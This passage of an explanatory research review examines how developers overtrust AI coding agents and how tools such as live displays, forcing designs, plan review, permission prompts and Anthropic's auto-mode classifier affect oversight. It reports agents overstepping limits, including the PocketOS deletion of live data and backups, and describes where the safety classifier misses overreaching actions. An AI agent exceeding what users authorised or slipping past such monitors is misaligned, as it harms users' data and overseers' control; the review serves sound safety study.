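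Even good highlights can make people stop looking too early. In one program, deleting a highlighted "0" made it pass all the tests but left an error in an unusual case. Three of the nine people who saw that highlight submitted the faulty version, about the same share as in the other groups, but they submitted it sooner. These numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. Neither kind of highlight would probably catch code that breaks a billing rule found only in a contract, since the faulty line would look normal to the model and to other programmers.

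### Showing what the code does

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues tried making AI-generated code easier to check in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (2023). They gave 17 people, mostly students, five AI suggestions for each of two tasks. Eight used an editor that continuously displayed the values each line produced. The other nine had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

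In one task, the program had to find the most common pair of letters in a text and settle ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions handled ties correctly, but three people without the display accepted one anyway. One of them relied partly on an incorrect code comment about how ties were settled. In the other task, two of the suggestions were correct, but in three attempts without the display, the person ran out of time before working out which suggestions to trust.

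Nobody with the display made either mistake. This is encouraging, but on each task a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five even if the display made no difference. It is still plausible that the display helped, because five of the eight people who had it noticed the ties by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person without it.

Suppose a customer switches plans in a 30-day month, and the display shows the billing code charging for 11 days on the old plan and 20 on the new one. Anyone can see that this is one day too many. If it shows 11 and 19 but the contract requires 10 and 20, the total is right, so the developer will notice the mistake only if she knows the contract.

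### Answering first, and reading explanations

A tool can also make people think before they see the AI's answer, using designs called cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. One design made people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately.

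When the AI was wrong, people chose its ingredient 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. The forcing designs also raised the share of people's choices that were correct from 8 to 27 percent. People without AI got the same questions right 49 percent of the time, so forcing undid less than half of the harm from the bad suggestions.

Across all the questions, forcing barely changed accuracy, with 57 percent correct compared with 56. That implies slightly worse results when the AI was right. The tradeoff would probably still be worthwhile for billing code, where the harm from a wrong suggestion can far exceed the benefit of a good one. The three forcing designs did not differ clearly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

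Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong. A company that chooses designs by user ratings could therefore reject the ones that help.

The finance colleague worked out five bills without seeing the agent's answers, which is what a forcing design would require. A tool could do something similar by asking the developer for one customer's expected charge before showing her the new code. This would mostly be a nuisance for routine dependency upgrades.

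Explanations are a more popular remedy, but they can increase overtrust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, and did not improve the combined performance of people and AI. The tasks didn't involve code, but the misleading comment about alphabetical ties seems to have had a similar effect. An explanation is probably more useful if the developer can check it, for example by following a link to the contract clause behind a calculation.

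### Labelling AI code

A provenance label tells the reviewer that an AI wrote the code. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked 28 people from a university to repair three Java programs containing 12 bugs. The researchers told only half the participants that GitHub Copilot had written the code.

People who were told that an AI had written the code fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs, while those who weren't told fixed 44.6 percent, a difference of about one and a half bugs per person. The people who were told also reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 didn't realise that the code came from an AI.

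The result is barely statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues' much larger review experiment found no clear effect of labels on what people accepted. The tasks may explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' participants were already looking for bugs, so knowing who wrote the code could help them anticipate certain kinds of bug. Some said they paid more attention to an AI's logic than to its syntax. Labels will also become less useful as agents write more of the code, because reviewers can't use a label that appears on nearly every pull request to decide which ones to read closely.

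A label showing that a change affects high-risk code might be more useful. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed and observed 15 professional engineers, who trusted standard boilerplate and security-critical code about equally. The tool gave no sign that one was riskier than the other. None of the engineers mentioned security in their first request, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview. A tool could label every change to billing or login code using only a list of folders.

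### Asking the agent how sure it is

An interface could show the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. Kaddour and colleagues found that such estimates were much too high. Agents also gave barely higher estimates when they succeeded than when they failed, so adjusting the estimates downwards would not be enough.

Suppose a developer picks at random one task that an agent completed correctly and one that it failed. If the agent's estimates of its chance of success carried no information, the successful task would have the higher estimate half the time. When agents made their estimates after finishing the work, the successful task had the higher estimate 51 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the model. When they made them before starting, it did so 53 to 64 percent of the time. The later estimates may be slightly worse because a plausible-looking patch raises a model's confidence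 as well as a developer's. Subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would correct the average but would not make the estimates better at separating successes from failures.

Doubts that arose during the work were no more informative. Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell in 97 percent of its runs, by a similar amount whether the run succeeded or failed. Telling the agents to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad patches. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad patches, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment used 100 difficult tasks, and its models date from around the end of 2025, so newer agents may do better.

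Other work also gives little reason to rely on stated confidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of obtaining confidence estimates from GPT-5.1 on five sets of tasks and reports that confidence exceeded the success rate every time. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports only a modest gain on SWE-bench Verified from using an agent's past experience, because failures there are hard to foresee.

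Researchers are also trying to predict success without relying on what the agent says about its own work. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a method of looking for signs of success in a model's internal activity while it works on coding tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) evaluates such forecasts by how often an agent succeeds if it attempts only the half of its tasks it is most confident about. Until such forecasts prove reliable on a team's own work, an interface would do better to show the agent's past success rate on similar tasks.

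### Reviewing a plan

Before changing any code, many coding agents can write a plan for the developer to approve. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) reports interviews with ten software practitioners about such plans. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the code later. One said that repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

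The researchers built a planning tool, Waypoint, in response. Its plans list what the agent could not inspect and show whether each assumption rests on the project's files, an outside source, a planned test or nothing. The developer can comment on or reject individual parts before approving the work. In a plan for the billing change, "the day of the switch counts under the old plan" could appear as an unsupported assumption, and someone in finance could correct it before the agent wrote any code. This works only if the agent recognises that it is making an assumption.

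Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes reviewing and revising | 8.2 | 18.0 |
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections or additions to required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Trust in the planning tool (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
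| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |

With Waypoint, developers put more effort into working out what the software should do and how to check it. They also trusted the tool more, but they did not do significantly better on a short comprehension quiz. A design meant to encourage scrutiny could therefore increase overtrust, unless the extra trust was justified.

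There is some evidence that plans made with Waypoint deserved more trust. When agents carried out the plans, they followed 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added with Waypoint and 11 of the 18 added in ordinary plan mode. However, every finished version passed the researchers' tests, including 16 written without any plan and one that left out the planned web and mobile changes. The tests were therefore too easy to show which plans deserved more trust, and the developers never saw the finished code. A better test of overtrust would include some plans with serious flaws and measure how often developers authorised them.

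### Approving one action at a time

Developers make a much smaller decision at a permission prompt, but they make it repeatedly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, whom an outside research company recruited for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no real effect.

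Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The automatic classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Some of the decline may be due to a change in who was still being tested, since people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts.

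The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. The developer might look more carefully at a command that could delete her customers' records. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore probably too low for people protecting their own work, but the true figure would have to be far higher for prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

In ordinary use, people rejected 3 percent of single permission requests but 39 percent of plans. Anthropic takes the 3 percent figure as a sign that many people approve without reading. But most commands are harmless, so a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. Rejecting a plan, meanwhile, may just mean asking for a better one. The experiment is stronger evidence of inattention, because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

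Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model judged that serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manual approval sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The flagged sessions weren't typical, so these percentages don't show how often agents cause harm in general.

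Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these findings. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, but it advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Approval prompts may also fail because they contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 where the user had allowed actions automatically and 31 where the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most prompts in current products show only the raw command on a single line. A warning that a command would permanently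 delete 1,200 customer records would be much easier to judge.

Showing fewer approval prompts might also reduce overtrust. Wu and colleagues found that many developers considered supervising agents mentally demanding, even though most said agents had reduced their overall workload. Experienced Claude Code users also turn on full auto-approval more often than new users, so too many prompts may lead users to turn them off entirely.

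### How the classifier makes mistakes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the auto mode classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't influence it. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower check then determines whether to block them.

In tests, this version of the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In the cases it missed, the classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" as permission for a forced update that overwrites the project's shared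 history.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test, in which automated permission systems missed some overreaching actions when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

The classifier almost certainly helps developers who approve everything, but Anthropic acknowledges that those who read every command carefully may be worse off if they stop.

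### Limiting the damage

Four common safeguards can help even when both the developer and the classifier make the wrong decision:

- A sandbox restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.
- A separate working copy lets the agent change the code without touching the version other people are using.
- A protected branch refuses changes to the project's main code until they meet set conditions, such as passing tests and a colleague's approval.
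- Undo restores an earlier state from saved versions of the code or backups of the data.

Suppose an agent attempts *a* harmful actions a year, a share *m* gets past whoever is checking, and each of those takes *h* hours to repair. The expected loss is *a* × *m* × *h* hours a year. Better judgement reduces *m*, while containment and undo mainly reduce *h*. With one attempt a year, a miss rate of 86 percent and a 40-hour repair, the expected loss is about 34 hours. Halving the miss rate would save about 17 hours. A reliable backup that cuts the repair to two hours would save more than 32, even if the developer checked no more carefully than before.

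In the PocketOS case, the agent could reach both a token for deleting live data and the backups. A sandbox that hid the token, or a backup stored out of the agent's reach, would have prevented most of the damage. Sandboxes take work to maintain, though. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs configuring and that giving the agent network access breaks the isolation. A developer who finds this work annoying may switch the sandbox off.

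Containment also can't make the billing code correct. The code has to leave the sandbox eventually, and a wrong formula can get into a protected branch if the tests pass and a colleague approves it. The company could keep such a mistake reversible for longer by holding new invoices for a day before sending them, or by using the new calculation for a few customers first.

### Trusting the safeguard too much

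Developers who no longer have to approve every command may start to trust the classifier more than they should. Research on automation bias gives some reason to expect this, and there is some evidence that people rely on safeguards this way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes practitioners who give agents more freedom inside a sandbox and require extra approval outside it, and Felder and colleagues' interviewees accepted plans they only half understood, partly because they could undo the work.

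Checking less makes sense when a mistake would be easy to reverse, and one purpose of a safeguard is to make that possible. It becomes overtrust when people give the agent more access than the safeguard can handle or forget what the safeguard doesn't cover. One interviewee skipped a section of a plan and later lost half an hour during deployment.

Anthropic's experiment gives a rough estimate of how much more risk people could take before losing the classifier's benefit. Testers let through 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the classifier let through 116. If those rates held in real work, an agent under the classifier could attempt almost eight times as many equally harmful actions before more got through than with manual approval. If the classifier missed 17 percent, as in the earlier test, the agent could attempt about five times as many. For someone who catches 95 percent of dangerous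 commands, relying on the classifier alone would more than double the number that get through, even if the agent attempted no more of them.

Each mistake could also do more harm. If a developer gives the agent the live database password because auto mode seems safe, a single missed command could do more damage than many smaller mistakes in a sandbox. A good test would randomly assign developers to auto mode or manual approval, then measure how much access they grant and how carefully they review the finished code.

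Developers could also misunderstand what the classifier checks. It looks for dangerous actions, and a wrong price calculation isn't one. In the version Anthropic described, ordinary edits to files inside the project didn't reach the classifier, because people could review them later. The agent could therefore rewrite the billing formula without triggering a warning, and the developer might assume from the lack of a warning that someone had checked it.
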